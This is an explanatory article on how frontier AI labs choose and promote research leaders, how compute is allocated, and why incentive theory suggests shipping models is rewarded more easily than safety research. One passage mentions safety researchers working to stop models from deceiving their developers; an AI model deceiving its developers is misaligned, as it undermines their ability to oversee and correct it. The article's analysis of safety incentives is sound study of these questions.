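# Promotion and research leadership in frontier AI labs

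## What does a research leader in a frontier AI lab decide?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A research leader is anyone there with authority over research staff, the computing budget or the choice of projects, whatever their job title. These few people decide how much of a lab's effort goes into capabilities research, which aims to make models do more, work better or cost less, and how much goes into safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm.

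One claim about research leaders is that labs reward releasing models and products more than safety research, and that leaders who rose through releases then fund more of the work they know. This is plausible but hard to check, because labs publish almost nothing about how they choose whom to promote. The available evidence consists of announcements, interviews, career histories and former employees' recollections, and much of it is about OpenAI.

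*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, applies the word "frontier" loosely to organisations working at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) legally defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties under the law.

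Few companies work at this scale. Epoch AI counts OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, as the five leading developers. It measures their compute, the computing power they use to train, test and run models, by the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s, and Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million. The width of that range reflects how little outsiders know about what happens inside these companies.

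### How a lab makes a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections in response to its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a specific use.

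In post-training, developers adapt the model by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in maths and coding, software can often check the answers instead. Post-training usually takes less compute than pre-training but a lot of labour.

Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They test for both ability and dangerous abilities, and a worrying result can change the release. Several developers have shipped models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Before release, engineers also connect the model to a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests.

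Capabilities researchers work at all of these stages, and in principle so do safety researchers. Safety researchers can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. In post-training they work on alignment, getting a model to pursue the goals and follow the limits its developers intend. They also study what goes on inside the model (interpretability) and design the tests for dangerous abilities. The two kinds of research overlap, though. Training a model on human preferences can make it both better behaved and more useful to paying customers, so a lab could classify the same project as either safety or capabilities work. A figure for a lab's safety spending is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which projects it includes.

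### Where the power lies

Research leaders decide which projects get compute, which a team needs to test an idea on a large model. In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen described how he divides compute as OpenAI's chief research officer. Every one to two months, he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. Chen wants the roughly 500 people in the research organisation to learn the priorities from what the leaders tell them and from who gets the chips. He said the hardest decisions are about the projects "we just can't fund right now", and agreed that people try to make backroom deals for more compute.

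This matters more because most of the compute goes to work other than a single training run that everybody agrees on. Chen said that exploration takes more compute than training the final model, and Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Frontier companies have many plausible directions to pursue and have to spend heavily to find out which ideas work at scale. Leaders have the most room to use their judgement, or taste, when choosing these experiments.

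Sources disagree about how widely OpenAI's leaders spread resources across different kinds of research. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* quotes an anonymous person familiar with the company's research, who said that original "blue-sky research" had become quite tough there and that life outside the central teams was "increasingly political". Chen rejected this and said that long-term, foundational research still received the majority of the compute. Both could be right, because work on the next generation of language models is exploratory by most standards but would still leave little compute for someone who wanted to try something else. Neither gave a breakdown or said how much safety research received. Public promises are a weak guide to how compute is allocated. OpenAI once pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured to a single safety team, but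 Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen sources, reported that the team got far less and that the company reassessed the team's compute budget every quarter.

Hiring is closely tied to compute, because hiring a researcher at OpenAI often means choosing a project. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year there and helped launch its coding agent Codex, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that his team's lead told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Researchers tended to work on their own ideas and see how they turned out, and problems they found boring or considered solved probably went untouched. A leader who recruits five people with the same interest may have started, without announcing it, a research agenda, which is a line of research that runs over several projects with its own people and resources. Leaders do some of this recruiting in person. Chen said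 that Meta had approached half of his direct reports, that its chief executive had hand-delivered soup to people he wanted to recruit, and that Chen had since delivered soup to people at Meta.

A research leader also decides which experiments join the next large training run. French-Owen says most ideas start small, and the promising ones go into a bigger run. The best research managers can connect many separate efforts into one training run. Nathan Lambert, who has run training projects at the non-profit institute Ai2, gives an example in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. For Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training project, his team evaluated about 1,000 versions of the model. Roughly 80% of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 19% used one with 70 billion, and only a handful ran at the full size of 405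 billion.

Pre-training gives researchers far fewer chances to contribute, because a lab makes only a few big runs a year and they have to fit their improvements into those. To Lambert, it seems impossible to widen the small group that makes the final decisions about design and data. Safety methods that must be applied at this stage, such as filtering the training data, compete for a place in the same few runs. Lambert warns leaders against including a colleague's contribution just to keep the peace, and against ordering a team to pursue a technical idea that the experiments do not support. Where labs follow this advice, experimental results limit favouritism, but only for work whose benefits show up in the experiments the lab runs.

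Lambert recommends keeping long-term research in a separate group, because the people building language models think about the next model or two and will always have something more urgent to do. Someone senior has to decide to create that group and then protect it.

Research leaders may also influence what their lab publishes. French-Owen wrote that OpenAI had many people working on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, but did not publish most of this work. He thought it should publish more. This is one engineer's view of one company in mid-2025, and he does not say who made the decision. If he is right, counting papers will underestimate the lab's safety research, and the people who did it will have less to show their next employer. California's law limits the secrecy somewhat by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks,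 and a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, though they may redact trade secrets.

It is hardest to tell who has the power to delay a release. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman, who is also a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled that the company held GPT-4 for about six months after finishing it, then launched it in March 2023. He also said that safety, security, alignment and capability are all requirements with their own standards, but he did not say who can stop a launch when a model meets one standard and misses another. California's law requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it does not specify who can refuse. Delays can also have causes unrelated to safety. Lambert describes senior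 directors who block a release until it includes their own teams' results, and he thinks that a lab run this way "will crumble".

### Posts and titles

The usual posts form a rough hierarchy. A team lead directs one project or a small group, proposes experiments and argues for compute. A vice president of research oversees several teams and usually has a say in their hiring and budgets. A chief research officer runs the research organisation. A chief scientist sets its scientific direction and may have a large staff or hardly any. The head of safety has the least settled job, which may cover safety research, the rules and filters on products, the tests before release, or some mixture of these.

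At OpenAI, job titles don't make clear who decides what. The company's announcement of Chen's appointment, *Leadership updates* (OpenAI, 2025), made the chief research officer responsible for progress in capability and safety, and for tying research closely to products. An MIT Technology Review interview, relayed by OODA Loop, described Chen and Pachocki as sharing the top research role. A year later, the headline of *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) referred to Pachocki alone. OpenAI also eliminated the separate post of head of safety. Its holder was leaving in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president role, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Jackson Chen, 2026) likewise reported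 that one executive would now oversee both. The merger could bring safety closer to the main training runs, but it could also mean that nobody at that level argues for safety alone when compute is short.

Executives above the research posts can also make decisions that shape research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on reporting by The Verge, wrote that Sam Altman remained OpenAI's chief executive while Brockman had taken over its daily operations. Brockman described the cancellation of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as a choice to concentrate scarce compute on other things. That decision changed what researchers could work on, although it would fall under product on an organisation chart.

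Several labs give the title "member of technical staff" to researchers and engineers of very different seniority, so it may belong to a recent graduate or to someone whose opinion decides a training run. Some companies also run a dual ladder, which lets people rise either as managers or as individual technical experts, so a senior expert may have a great deal of influence but no staff. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a person can approve or refuse than what their title is.

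### Four routes to a post

Some research leaders founded their company, as Brockman did. Others rose from within, like Chen, who joined OpenAI as a researcher in 2018 and became chief research officer in 2025. Labs also hire senior people from outside, often from each other. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a prominent AI researcher from Meta's Superintelligence Labs. French-Owen noticed in 2025 that OpenAI was filling more senior posts this way. A leader can also arrive through an acquisition, as Demis Hassabis did in 2014 when Google bought DeepMind, which he had co-founded.

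The routes overlap, and Hassabis could count under two of them. They are worth separating because a lab's promotion criteria apply directly only to internal promotion. Nobody promoted the founders. Outside hires have usually been promoted by another employer first, and a lab that buys a company may take on its leaders along with its technology. So even if a lab's internal promotions heavily reward shipping, that might explain little about who holds the top positions.

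### From promotion criteria to the next leaders

The claim about shipping and safety describes a chain of causes. Promotion criteria determine who becomes a research leader, and research leaders allocate staff and compute. Their allocations determine which research agendas grow, and researchers working on those agendas gain the achievements that win the next promotion. If all of this holds, a small initial preference could compound over the years.

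Showing that a lab's promotion criteria select a certain kind of person would require the criteria and the names of those the lab passed over. Career histories include only the people who were promoted, so they are open to a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who was chosen or who stayed rather than from anything the post did to them. For example, if safety researchers tend to quit before they become senior, people who ship products will fill the top posts even under neutral criteria.

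Showing that a lab's choice of leader affects how it allocates resources would require data on compute and headcount by project before and after a change of leader, ideally compared with a similar lab that faced the same competition and kept its leader. Without that comparison, it is easy to reverse cause and effect, because a company that has already decided to concentrate on products will look for a leader who has shipped them. Leaders' public statements are a poor substitute for this data. Pachocki's own account of his work begins with a project on training reasoning models, yet *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. This is some evidence that a background in capabilities research doesn't fix a person's views, but it doesn't show how his lab allocated its compute.

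The most plausible step is that resource allocation then shapes the research, but this also needs checking. Some safety work may be limited more by a lack of good people or ideas than by a lack of chips, and an agenda that gets few resources at one lab may do well at another. A fair test would compare what similar teams produced on different budgets, including unpublished work.

Checking the last step, from well-funded research to the next leaders, requires many years of promotion and departure records, most of which don't exist yet. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and French-Owen estimated in 2025 that nearly everyone in its leadership was doing a drastically different job than two or three years earlier.

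## What do labs say they promote people for?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both advertised for staff to run their promotion systems. These job ads are the closest thing to official documents on the subject, and they contain more about how the systems are organised than about what a researcher has to do to be promoted. Current and former employees have described the requirements more directly, but each saw only one part of one company.

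Job advertisements have limits as evidence. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed the leading labs' open roles for Epoch AI. They warn that a posting shows which roles a company wants to fill, not who already works there, and that one listing may lead to ten hires or none. Similarly, an advertisement for someone to redesign promotions shows what a company intends, but its managers may do something else. They also found that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. A company-wide promotion system therefore has to suit many people who do no research, and its general wording may leave out any rules specific to research teams.

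### Anthropic

Anthropic seems to have set up its formal system quite recently. In 2025, it advertised for a *Performance Programs Lead* to build performance systems "from the ground up" and coach managers in evaluating their teams. The same year, it looked for its first specialist in variable pay, meaning bonuses and other pay that depends on performance, to shape how the company would "incentivize and reward performance".

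By June 2026, Anthropic held reviews twice a year. Its advertisement for a *Performance and Talent Program Manager* put one person in charge of these reviews, promotions and the feedback staff get between reviews. The manager would also revise the rating scale, how managers calibrate their ratings against each other, and the promotion criteria, based on data, managers' comments and the company's changing needs. The advertisement does not list the criteria, explain who makes the final decision or mention separate criteria for researchers.

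According to the advertisement, Anthropic wanted review results to inform more than promotions. They would also inform succession (who takes over an important post), the identification of critical staff, and decisions about where to deploy people. A researcher's ratings could therefore help put them on the shortlist for a leadership job years later. If reviewers gave even slightly too little credit to some kind of work, the people who did it could miss out on leadership jobs as well as promotions. Nothing in the advertisement suggests that reviewers undervalue safety research in this way.

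The closest thing to a published standard for researchers is a passage Anthropic puts near the end of both advertisements. Anthropic says there that it works as a single team on a few large research efforts, and that it greatly values communication skills. It also says it values "impact", defined as advancing its long-term goals of "steerable, trustworthy AI", over work on smaller and more specific puzzles. Taken literally, this should help safety researchers, because making a model steerable and trustworthy is much of what alignment means. But it could hurt some of them, because a researcher who spends two years on one narrow question about a model's internal workings may have less to show by this standard than a colleague who contributed to a big training run. The passage is also meant to attract applicants, so it is weak evidence of how managers choose between candidates for promotion.

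Job titles don't reveal much about what labs promote people for either. In July 2025, Anthropic told applicants on its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, that research and engineering hires "all share a single title", member of technical staff. It explained that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. It also said that engineers had written parts of all its papers, often as first author, and would have as much input into its direction as anyone else. By 30 November 2026, Anthropic had changed the page's heading to *Shape how AI meets the world* and removed the sentence about the single title, but it still promised engineers equal input.

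Anthropic still uses the title "member of technical staff". Dunham (2026), in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*, reported figures from Revelio Labs, which analyses job postings and LinkedIn profiles. In October 2026, 33% of Anthropic's staff and 30% of OpenAI's held the title, as did 75% at Thinking Machines Lab, a newer company. Revelio's economist Caelan Wilkie-Rogers noted that the labs don't add a rank to the title, whereas older technology companies usually do, such as Oracle with its "principal" members of technical staff.

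People who share a job title can still be at different levels. Wilkie-Rogers told Dunham he understood from conversations with people at Anthropic that the company has internal levels and pay bands. This is second-hand, but Anthropic's own job advertisement supports it by tying the years of experience it asks for to "internal job level requirements". Anthropic's researchers can presumably rise several levels without changing their title on LinkedIn.

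This makes the claim about shipping and safety harder to test. The obvious test would be to compare how quickly safety and capabilities researchers with similar experience move up. An outsider with career histories can see when someone becomes a team lead or a vice president, but not the smaller promotions before that, where the two groups may start to diverge. Wilkie-Rogers suggests that labs may benefit from broad titles because they make it harder for rival recruiters to work out what somebody does.

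The prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing is a stronger source on the company's top executives. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) describes share grants that the board promised in 2026 to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Some of the shares depend on their staying at the company and some on the listing. These conditions concern pay rather than promotion, and both Amodeis are co-founders, so the grants are weak evidence of how Anthropic judges a researcher.

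### OpenAI

OpenAI also had some kind of career ladder before it had anyone whose main job was to manage it. In 2025, it advertised for a *Senior Manager, Talent Programs*, the "first dedicated leader" for work that included promotions, performance reviews, career ladders and levels, and moves between teams. The new manager would run the existing programmes and add others. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised a job more directly concerned with choosing leaders, *Senior Talent & Succession Program Manager*. This manager would design the company's talent reviews, its succession planning and the way it makes decisions about critical roles, and would turn its "talent philosophy" into simple procedures that its leaders could use.

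OpenAI has no fixed promotion cycles, according to *Inside OpenAI* (Ojstersek, 2026), a newsletter article based on a conversation with Sulman Choudhry, the head of engineering for ChatGPT. Someone who consistently works at the next level can be promoted at any time of year. Managers meet regularly to compare their judgements of groups of engineers, such as everyone who joined in the past 90 days or the most senior engineers in the organisation. Because they do this all year, formal reviews sometimes become a formality, and the company sometimes cancels them.

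This sounds looser than the programmes in OpenAI's advertisements. The two may describe different parts of the company, since Choudhry manages engineers who build a product and Ojstersek was writing for engineers. Research scientists may not go through the same process. Choudhry also had reason to present the system favourably, because he was speaking as a senior manager at a company that wants to recruit.

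If OpenAI does treat researchers this way, it could help or hurt safety work. A manager who understands a difficult piece of safety research could reward it promptly, without persuading a committee of strangers. But "the next level" means little until somebody defines it, and researchers who depend on their managers' continuous judgement risk being passed over if those managers think little of their subject.

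The most direct statement about how OpenAI chooses its leaders comes from Calvin French-Owen, who worked there for about a year as an engineer and helped launch Codex. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, which he published in July 2025, three weeks after leaving, he wrote that the company had historically promoted leaders mainly for their ability to have good ideas and then execute them. He said many very competent leaders were not very good at presenting to the whole company or at political manoeuvring, and he thought those skills mattered less at OpenAI than they might elsewhere. He called the company "very meritocratic" and said the best ideas tended to win.

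This standard appears neutral between safety and capabilities, since a good idea can be about either, but its effect depends largely on what counts as execution. The project French-Owen knew best was Codex, which a team of about eight engineers, four researchers and a few others took from the first lines of code to a public launch in seven weeks. On a team like that, everyone can see who executed. A safety researcher may need much longer to find out whether a method works, and may then have only a negative result to report. French-Owen doesn't discuss how OpenAI judged such cases, and he never says that it preferred launches to safety research.

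There are other reasons not to treat his account as company policy. He joined in May 2024, so his description of how OpenAI had "historically" chosen its leaders must come partly from colleagues. The company roughly tripled during his year there, to more than 3,000 people. He cautioned that there was no single OpenAI experience, and that research, product and sales teams worked on very different timescales. The anonymous source who found life outside OpenAI's central research teams "increasingly political" would probably disagree that manoeuvring counts for little.

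French-Owen's remark that boring or solved problems tended to go untouched might matter for safety more than he intended. One would expect such neglect in a company where people rise by having ideas, and some safety work is dull. Somebody has to run much the same tests for dangerous abilities on each new model and keep the filters working after a product changes, and neither task looks very original to colleagues. However, capabilities research also has dull jobs, such as cleaning data, and the labs clearly get those done. A lab can assign boring work or pay extra for it when it cares enough about the result.

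OpenAI's promotion criteria also explain less about who holds senior roles as the company hires more senior people from outside. French-Owen generally favoured these hires because he thought the company benefited from new people.

Ojstersek reports that OpenAI relies heavily on personal networks for hiring, especially for leadership roles, and expects leaders to attract good engineers. French-Owen described a very significant flow of engineers from Meta to OpenAI, and thought OpenAI resembled the early Meta in many ways. People tend to know others who have done similar work, so a company that recruits through its leaders' contacts could end up with more leaders of the same kind even if its promotion criteria were balanced. The same would apply to a lab whose leaders came from safety research. Nobody has published figures showing how strong this effect is at OpenAI.

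Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates*, reported in October that OpenAI was testing how applicants think and how they would contribute to its goal of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Such an interview might favour people who take safety seriously, but it might equally favour people who are good at talking about the mission, whether or not they have spent years on safety research. The pilot is for job candidates and doesn't apply to existing employees who want to lead a team.

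### Google and other large technology companies

Google's promotion system is much better known than those of the younger labs because so many of its engineers have written about it. They move up through numbered levels, from level 3 for most new graduates to ranks such as distinguished engineer and Google Fellow. These are the technical ranks of a dual ladder, which has a separate track for managers.

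For many years, a Google engineer who wanted a promotion put together a packet of evidence, including reviews by colleagues, and a committee of more senior people from outside the team decided. This protected engineers from a manager who disliked them or wanted to promote a favourite. But the committee had never worked with the candidate and could judge only what was in the packet.

In *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018), Michael Lynch, a software engineer who left Google that year, describes being turned down for promotion. He had worked hard to repair and maintain an old data system, but the promotion committee rejected him because he could not demonstrate the effect of his work. He then began choosing tasks by how they would look to the next committee. This is one engineer's story, but it fits a complaint Google engineers have made for years, that they get promoted for launching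 something new but not for maintaining it. People who make this complaint often use it to explain why Google starts so many products and later abandons them.

In 2022, Google replaced its twice-yearly performance reviews with GRAD, short for Googler Reviews and Development. Most employees now get one rating a year, though they can still be promoted twice a year. Google made the change partly to cut the time people spent on paperwork. It did not obviously address the complaint about launches, because Google still rates people by their impact, on a scale from "not enough" to "transformative". An engineer who prevents a failure still has to convince someone that it would otherwise have happened.

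Lynch's experience is a poor guide to how Google DeepMind promotes research scientists, because he maintained software in a different part of the company, under the older system. A research scientist can point to papers and to results that other scientists have reproduced, and may never need to launch anything. Safety researchers who publish could do well under such a standard, but those whose work stays inside the company, for instance because it describes a dangerous ability in detail, would have a harder time.

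*Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025), a paper on trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse and harm on online platforms, discusses researchers in the technology industry more broadly. It says that companies may count how many studies a researcher completes per quarter, or look at how the research affected a product or revenue, before granting a promotion, a raise or stock. Useful effects include new features, user growth and keeping existing users. The paper names Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge and Jigsaw, a Google unit, as exceptions, where researchers can serve the business and contribute to their field at once.

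Menking and colleagues' account is relevant because the people it describes also work on preventing harm, inside companies whose main products are something else. But the account is broad, draws on the writers' own experience in several sectors, and doesn't cover how any frontier lab promotes people. At most, it makes the claim about shipping more plausible for labs owned by large technology companies, such as Google and Meta, if those labs judge research the way their parent companies do.

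### What xAI offers for safety and for training

xAI, SpaceX's AI arm (listed by Epoch AI as SpaceXAI and called SpaceXSI in some of its own job advertisements), tells applicants how it chooses leaders. According to its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement from June 2026, the company has a flat structure, expects everyone to do hands-on work, and gives leadership to those who "show initiative and consistently deliver excellence". The company used the same introduction in advertisements for pre-training, post-training and interpretability, so officially the same rule applies to all three. This promotion criterion is very vague, since it would fit both a safety researcher who finds a serious flaw in a model before release and somebody who gets the model released on time.

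The company's advertisements also allow a rough comparison of pay for safety and capabilities work:

| Post at xAI | Kind of work | Advertised annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Capabilities | $180,000–600,000 |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | Mainly capabilities | $180,000–600,000 |
| Pre-training | Capabilities | $180,000–440,000 |
| Safety (alignment) | Safety | $180,000–440,000 |
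| Interpretability | Safety | $180,000–440,000 |
| Safety of Imagine, its image and video generator | Safety | $180,000–440,000 |

The two best-paid posts are both in capabilities research. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement for model training and its April 2026 advertisement for post-training, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), both have an upper limit of $600,000. None of the three safety posts goes above $440,000. The model-training advertisement also lists experience of training models that millions of people use as a big advantage. This is a clear case of a lab rewarding people for having shipped something, although any company hiring someone to train models would be expected to value that experience.

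Copies of xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement for pre-training give the same pay range as the safety posts, and few jobs at a lab are more central to capabilities. The pay ranges therefore don't establish that xAI values safety research less. Perhaps xAI was paying more for particular skills that rivals also wanted, such as reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), rather than for capabilities research in general.

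The advertisements' dates could explain part of the gap, since salaries in the industry change quickly. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Alignment)* had closed by December 2025 and its *Member of Technical Staff, Interpretability* (2026) appeared in February, both before the post-training advertisement. But xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) advertisement for Imagine safety appeared in June, about a month after the post-training one, and still had the lower limit. That job is close to a product, so it is weak evidence of what xAI would have offered an alignment researcher at the time.

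Advertised ranges are also a crude measure of pay. All six start at $180,000, so a strong safety researcher could earn more than an average person in model training. The ranges also leave out equity, which can be worth more than salary at these companies. A higher limit might mean that xAI wanted more senior people in those posts, but the shared title doesn't indicate their rank or whether they would control any staff or compute.

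Applicants for xAI's alignment post were to attend two technical sessions, where they would solve concrete problems with a language model, either as research or as engineering. They would then present their best past work and their vision for the company to a small audience. This is a demanding interview for someone whose ideas the company expects to use, and it does not suggest that xAI regarded alignment as a junior or clerical job, regardless of the pay.

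### Whether safety work counts

None of this evidence shows a lab counting safety work for or against a promotion. Anthropic comes closest to doing so. Its careers page lists a "race to the top on safety" among its principles, and its Performance Programs Lead was supposed to create a culture of feedback that fit the company's mission and values. One reviewer at Anthropic could take this as a reason to promote someone who had made a model safer, while another could reason that all of Anthropic's work serves its mission, so a researcher who had made the model better at coding would have just as good a case.

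The same problem affects the other standards that labs and their employees have described. Good ideas, impact and excellence can all include safety research, but whoever applies these standards has to decide what counts. A lab with neutral criteria could still favour shipping if its managers found a successful launch easier to recognise than a prevented harm.

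## Why might shipping a model be easier to reward than safety research?

When one of a worker's two duties is easier to measure and reward, the worker shifts effort to it from the other, even if the employer wants both done. Economists call this the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the standard account in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They were trying to explain why most employees get a fixed wage, when earlier theory implied that employers should tie pay to results much more often.

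Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. They showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly. Some teachers even cheat. In 1989, one in South Carolina gave pupils test answers to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

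### How the model works

In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The effort benefits the employer but burdens the worker, for example by taking time or causing fatigue. The employer can't see the effort, only signals of it that depend partly on luck. The employer pays a fixed wage plus an amount for each unit of measured performance.

The worker adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more only just makes up for the added burden. That burden can depend on the worker's other tasks. If two tasks draw on the same working hours, spending more time on one makes any work on the other more burdensome.

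The employer sets the rewards knowing how the worker will respond. If the tasks don't affect each other, the best reward for each depends on how valuable the task is and how well the employer can measure it. A noisy measure calls for a weaker reward because it makes pay depend partly on luck, and people who dislike risk want compensation for that. If the tasks compete for time, the employer also has to count the effort that each reward draws away from the other tasks. And if it can't measure one of these tasks at all, it can use pay to encourage that task only by rewarding the others less.

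Holmstrom and Milgrom give the extreme case of a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily tell whether the job finished on time, but can't measure the builder's attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time. This result assumes that people will do some work without any incentive, and will divide it as the employer prefers if they have no reason to do otherwise.

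Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model best suited to commissions and piece rates over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A promotion can take several years to earn and depends on more than a formula, so the model is less well suited to research leaders.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher puts effort *s* into shipping and effort *r* into safety research. Each unit of shipping brings a reward of *a*, and each unit of safety research a reward of *b*. These include everything the researcher gains from the work, such as pay, better promotion prospects and reputation. The effort costs the researcher

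½*s*² + ½*r*² + ½*sr*

The first two terms mean that each kind of work gets harder the more of it someone does. The third makes the two compete, since every unit of shipping adds half a unit to the cost of doing a little more safety research, and the reverse. The researcher therefore stops adding effort when

*a* = *s* + *r*/2 and *b* = *r* + *s*/2

Solving these two equations gives

*s* = (*a* − *b*/2) / 0.75 and *r* = (*b* − *a*/2) / 0.75

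as long as neither answer is negative. The numbers below are only illustrative, because nobody has measured these rewards or costs at a frontier lab.

| Reward for shipping (*a*) | Reward for safety (*b*) | Effort on shipping (*s*) | Effort on safety (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

In the first case, the lab rewards safety research half as well as shipping, and the researcher does no safety research. Once the researcher is putting one unit of effort into shipping, the first bit of safety research costs 0.5 per unit, which is exactly what it earns. The lab could truthfully say that it rewards safety research and still get none. With these costs, the researcher starts safety research only when its reward is more than half the reward for shipping.

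In the second case, the lab raises the reward for safety research to 0.8. The researcher's safety effort rises from zero to 0.4 and shipping effort falls from 1 to 0.8, so total effort rises from 1 to 1.2. Safety research still gets half as much effort as shipping, although its reward is 80% as large.

In the third case, the lab leaves the safety reward at 0.5 and cuts the shipping reward to 0.8. Safety effort rises to about 0.13, but shipping effort falls by about 0.27, twice what safety research gains. A company racing its competitors would probably strongly object to that. Raising the safety reward works much better here, but the lab can do that only if it can recognise good safety research.

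Suppose the lab can't measure safety research, and its researchers do some of it purely because they care about it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula then gives the best reward for shipping. With the costs above and a perfect measure of shipping, that reward equals the value to the lab of one more unit of shipping minus half the value of one more unit of safety research. If both are worth 1, the lab should set the reward at 0.5. If safety research is worth twice as much as shipping, the lab should not reward shipping at all.

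The formula uses the value *to the lab*. If an accident would mostly hurt people outside the company, a lab might reward shipping heavily because it gains more from shipping, even without a measurement problem. Both explanations predict much the same promotions, so a list of who rose at a lab isn't enough to distinguish between them.

The example also assumes that shipping and safety research interfere with each other. When safety methods improve products, the two might instead help each other, so a bigger reward for shipping could lead to more safety research.

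Labs can reduce the problem by splitting the work between people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest to measure, and offer strong incentives only to the second. A separate safety team is a rough version of this, and it stops safety researchers from drifting into product work before a launch. However, they can still transfer to a product team, and they may compete with product researchers for the same senior posts, so the greater rewards for product work can still affect which career they choose.

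### Where the two kinds of work differ

This matters for labs only if safety research is harder to measure and reward than shipping a model. That depends on the project, but the two probably differ in four ways.

Shipping a model can produce results sooner than safety research. A project as quick as OpenAI's seven-week Codex launch could start and finish between two of Anthropic's twice-yearly reviews. A researcher trying to stop models from deceiving their developers may need years, and may not know whether a method works until much more capable models exist. Their manager has to judge them before then, on evidence that is a weak predictor of the eventual result.

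Some evidence from biology suggests that patient funding changes what researchers do. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity that tolerates early failure and gives people a lot of freedom. It compared them with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which had shorter review cycles and expected specific results. After their appointment, the Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group would suggest, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also produced 35% more papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

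The Hughes appointments also brought money and prestige, and the institute picked people it expected to do well. Azoulay and his co-authors tried to account for this by choosing a comparison group with similar records, but they couldn't assign the funding at random. Their results also apply to any exploratory research, so a lab that expects quick results in its reviews might reduce original capabilities research as well as safety research.

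Individual credit isn't clearly easier to assign for shipping a model than for safety research. A frontier model is the work of hundreds of people, and it may be impossible to tell how much any one of them improved it. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that, for this reason, rewarding individual projects can draw people away from team efforts. A safety paper with three authors could make a much clearer case for promotion than a small improvement to a training run.

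The leader of a launch, though, can claim credit more easily, because colleagues know who led it and the company can see how many people use the product. So safety researchers may be at a disadvantage in getting credit mainly when they compete with launch leaders, which is also when research leadership posts are at stake.

A successful safeguard often produces no visible result. If a safety team halves the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, the chance of a year without an accident rises from 98% to 99%. A manager who sees one such year learns almost nothing about whether the team's work made a difference, and even ten in a row would be weak evidence. If an accident does happen, the team may get the blame even though it did its job well.

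A lab can test a safeguard without waiting for accidents. Before release, it can attack its own model and count how many attacks succeed with and without the safeguard. This shows whether the safeguard works against dangers that testers know how to imitate. It is less useful for failures that nobody has thought of, or that would appear only when a model had more freedom than it gets in a test.

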